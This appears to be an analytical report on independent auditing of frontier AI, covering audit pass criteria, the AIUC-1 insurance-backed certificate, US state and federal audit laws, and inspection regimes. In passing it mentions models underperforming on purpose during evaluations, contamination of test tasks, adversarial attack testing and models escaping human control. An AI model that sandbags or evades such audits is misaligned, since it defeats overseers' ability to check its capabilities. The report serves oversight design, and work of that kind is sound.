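| Who checks | An outside tester reruns 40 tasks picked at random and adds 40 secret ones |

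The number of attempts matters because a hacker can keep trying. A model that succeeds at a task on 5 per cent of attempts will usually fail if the developer tests it once, but has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

The number of tasks matters too. If the model solves 15 out of 100, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 22 per cent, so the developer hasn't shown that it is below 20 per cent. If it solves 60 out of 400, the observed rate is the same, but the plausible maximum falls to about 18 per cent and the model passes. The criterion therefore gives the developer a reason to test on more tasks.

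The auditor would check the date on the plan, confirm that the tested model is the one the company released, compare the rerun results with the originals, and see whether anyone released a model that had failed. According to Brundage and colleagues, an auditor at level 1 might report finding no evidence in three weeks that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyber attack. At level 2, the auditor could report having reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its release rule.

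Even this criterion has gaps. Somebody still has to choose the 20 per cent, and a model might do badly on purpose. A level 2 auditor would look for signs of this inside the model, though no method is sure to find them. The developer also must not train the model on the test tasks, and hidden markers in the tasks can help an auditor detect whether it did.

### AIUC-1, a certificate with insurance attached

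One certificate already on the market involves testing what an AI system does. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents that companies sell to other businesses, such as a customer service agent that can issue refunds.

According to Schellman, an outside auditor collects evidence and writes a report, while AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. The tests put the agent through thousands of hostile situations, and the company has to repeat them every quarter. The accounting firm Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation as an AIUC-1 auditor, says auditors must also review the code, settings and logs of the working product. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, by contrast, could approve a test plan without anyone outside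 the company testing the product.

The certification body LRQA names UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs among the early holders of the AIUC-1 certificate. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first to obtain an insurance policy based on the certificate, after more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that certified companies could display an AIUC-1 mark in its public registry, where buyers can look for it.

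AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser, a cybersecurity specialist, compares this with the credit rating agencies that gave inflated ratings to paying clients before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that a bad certificate would cost them money because they would have to pay claims.

Insuring the agents it certifies gives AIUC less reason to be careful when other insurers share the losses. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 from certifying and insuring a risky agent that has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $5 million claim. The expected loss is $100,000, so AIUC should refuse if it bears the whole risk. If other insurers take on 80 per cent of the losses, AIUC's expected loss falls to $20,000 and it expects to make money by approving the agent. AIUC also has no financial reason to guard against harm that the policy doesn't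 cover. The certificate covers the agent a customer buys, so it provides little information about how a frontier developer trains its models or guards their weights.

### Private verifiers in state law

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. On 6 July 2026 its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers to have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a first among the states. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor must be independent and experienced, and the developer must hand over all the necessary material. Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027, but the rules on safety frameworks and audits take effect on a different date.

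The Illinois act follows California's SB 53 closely, so much of the audit will probably compare a developer's conduct with the framework it wrote for itself. That could expose broken commitments, but it would put little pressure on a developer whose framework contains few of them.

California has passed laws to organise AI auditing but does not yet require companies to hire auditors. In September 2026 its governor signed SB 813, which sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, as CIO Dive reports. Companies that want an audit will find it easier to identify a suitable auditor. The state still has to decide which organisations qualify under SB 813, and ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* says these organisations will need the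 expertise to assess models.

Two other states have moved more cautiously. Virginia has ordered a study of verification organisations, according to Fathom (2026), which campaigns for such organisations and sponsored the Californian bill. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot. Fathom says verifiers in the pilot would assess products against standards that the state sets.

### Washington's accord and the bills in Congress

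On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary safety accord. Each company has until 31 December to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The accord is non-binding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), and a company that misses the date faces no penalty. The companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). They may therefore hire auditors before settling what the auditors should check against.

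Bills in Congress would go further. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would license private verifiers, let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model by emergency order, and stop states from passing new laws on the same subjects, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. Fathom favours the bill because verifiers could compete to improve their methods and the government could revoke their licences if their work failed. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the July version as pending in committee.

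Trahan has since revised the bill, but Obernolte has not yet formally backed the new version. Hashim and colleagues compare the revised FRONTIER Act with two rival bills, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would leave stronger state laws in place and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts rely on private verifiers, but only MONITOR would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or outside use.

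| Measure | Outside check | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois act | Compulsory yearly audit | Law, most of it in force from January 2027 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State framework for verifiers, registry of auditors | Signed |
| Virginia SB 384 | Study only | Signed |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Voluntary pilot | Passed by the legislature |
| White House accord | Auditor hired by 31 December | Signed, non-binding |
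| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers | July version in committee, revised version proposed |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers and government approval | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | Discussion draft |

### The case for private standards

All these measures require somebody to decide what good practice is. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that private bodies should make most of these decisions, through voluntary standards that companies, engineers, academics and civil society write together. These bodies draw on people who know the technology, can revise a document faster than a legislature can amend a law, and can publish one standard for many countries. Companies can also try competing standards and keep the best.

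Mueller and Yoo call this a "second-best" solution. They concede that the ideal system would be democratic, expert, fast and cheap to enforce, but no real institution is all of these. Standards should therefore be compared with actual regulation, including its delays and gaps, rather than with an ideal regulator.

The precedents cited for private standards include the internet and mobile phones, where such standards worked very well. But a phone that doesn't meet the network's standard can't make calls, so its maker has to comply. A model with weak safeguards still works well for most customers, and may be cheaper and more helpful. Safety standards therefore need outside pressure to make companies comply.

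Industry influence is a more familiar worry. The people who know most about frontier models tend to work for the companies that sell them. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups urged that the government, not AI companies, should set binding standards, with compulsory independent audits. Mueller and Yoo accept that industry can capture a standards body, but think that careful rules on participation and government support can limit the danger. The government could also decide how much risk is acceptable and leave private experts to decide how to measure it. A company that influenced the choice of test could still do damage, but it couldn't vote for a higher limit on risk.

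Standards can also be slow to change. The current edition of ISO 9001 replaced one from 2015. A private standard can keep up if one company controls it, and AIUC updates its standard every quarter. But that company doesn't have to persuade many other people, so its standard loses some of the legitimacy that comes from broad agreement. A law may be no quicker, since most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months.

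Updating a standard quickly doesn't help if the certificate describes an old model. A developer that changed its product every week would go through 156 versions before a three-year certificate expired. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safeguards, and to lapse or drop a level when these change. This would work well for a new model or tool, but less well for small changes that add up, because experts haven't agreed how large a change should trigger a new audit.

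The Pentagon's plan to assess about 100,000 suppliers showed how hard it is to find enough auditors, but there are far fewer frontier developers. If a level 2 audit took ten specialists six months, six developers would need 30 specialist-years annually. But people who understand biological weapons, hacking or alignment and have no stake in the companies are hard to find, because many experts own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, letting specialists work under a lead auditor, and barring only the lead auditor from owning shares directly. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, because a small firm that feared a lawsuit might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest models.

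An audit can also do harm if people trust it too much. A politician might resist stricter rules because a developer had passed a level 1 audit, even though that audit would miss anything the developer hid on purpose. The proposed remedy is a public summary that states the level, the scope and what the auditor didn't examine. The summary will help regulators and insurers more than ordinary buyers, many of whom don't read the scope of the certificates they already get.

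### Two checks that became stricter

Car crash tests show how a weak check can improve. In 1995 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began rating cars on a crash in which 40 per cent of the front hits a barrier. Carmakers learned to do well on this test, but people still died in cars with good ratings, often because the crash struck only the front corner. In 2012 the institute added a test in which only 25 per cent of the front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. It first tested 11 luxury and near-luxury cars, and only three got one of the top two ratings.

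Carmakers then strengthened the driver's side, and some neglected the passenger's side because the institute didn't test it. In 2016 the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small sport utility vehicles with good driver-side ratings, and only one would have earned a good rating. The neglect lasted until the institute began rating the passenger's side the following year.

Nuclear inspections became stricter after they failed to detect a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency had mainly checked the material that governments declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run the programme partly at a site they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access, sometimes at a day's notice or less, and lets them take environmental samples. It applies only to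 countries that accept it. AI audits that rely on what developers choose to show have much the same weakness as the older inspections.

In both cases, inspectors tightened the check because they learned about failures it had missed. AI auditors could do the same only if developers report their incidents.

### Routes that need no certificate

Governments, courts and insurers can also influence developers without a certificate.

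| Route | What it depends on | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duties | Truthful reports and someone who reads them | Incidents, test results, reasons for a release | A company can report bad practice and continue |
| Liability | A victim who can prove the cause, and a company that can pay | Harm that courts can trace | The payment comes after the harm |
| Insurance terms | Enough past claims to set a price | Frequent, limited losses | Too little data on disasters |
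| Government inspection | Skilled staff with legal powers | Secret or disputed matters | Slow to set up, open to political pressure |

Disclosure is the easiest place to start, and SB 53 and the EU code already require some of it. It also provides information that the other routes need. A court needs records to decide who was at fault, and an insurer needs a history of incidents to set a price.

One advantage of liability is that nobody has to list good practices in advance. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended things their models do to third parties, which seems to describe the breach of the Medicare website. A developer would then have a reason to prevent such acts by whatever method worked best. But the threat weakens when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm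 is $100 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would have a financial reason to refuse a $20 billion safeguard, even if the safeguard were well worth the price to everyone else.

Insurance works better for an agent that sometimes issues the wrong refund than for a model that escapes human control. After thousands of refund claims, an insurer would know which safeguards reduce losses and could charge less to companies that use them. It has no such record for models escaping control. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to help mostly with the everyday risks of using AI, and less with the uncertain risks of developing frontier models. They also propose that governments require audits before buying AI for health or defence, but a developer that doesn't sell to governments could ignore such a rule.

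### Practices that nobody can measure yet

Government inspection suits these practices best, because an inspector can use judgement, while certification requires a pass mark. For alignment, an inspector inside the company could read the developer's argument that a model is safe, ask for the results it left out, and talk to researchers without their managers present. If the answers were poor, the inspector could demand more tests or recommend that the government delay the model. American regulators already place staff inside nuclear power plants and the largest banks.

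Inspectors who rely on judgement might disagree about the same model, and one who hopes for a job at the company might be too lenient. Written reasons, a right of appeal and a waiting period before inspectors can join the industry would reduce these problems. A government would also have to compete with AI companies for staff, so it might need to hire private specialists for some of the tests. Once researchers could reliably measure something inspectors had been judging, a standards body could turn that measure into a criterion, and inspectors could move on to harder questions.

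Inspection alone would not make a developer stop while its competitors carried on. According to Hashim and colleagues, the government's AI standards centre could, under the SAFE AI Act, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. If the centre held every American developer to similar limits, a company that paused would fall less far behind its American rivals, though foreign developers could continue.
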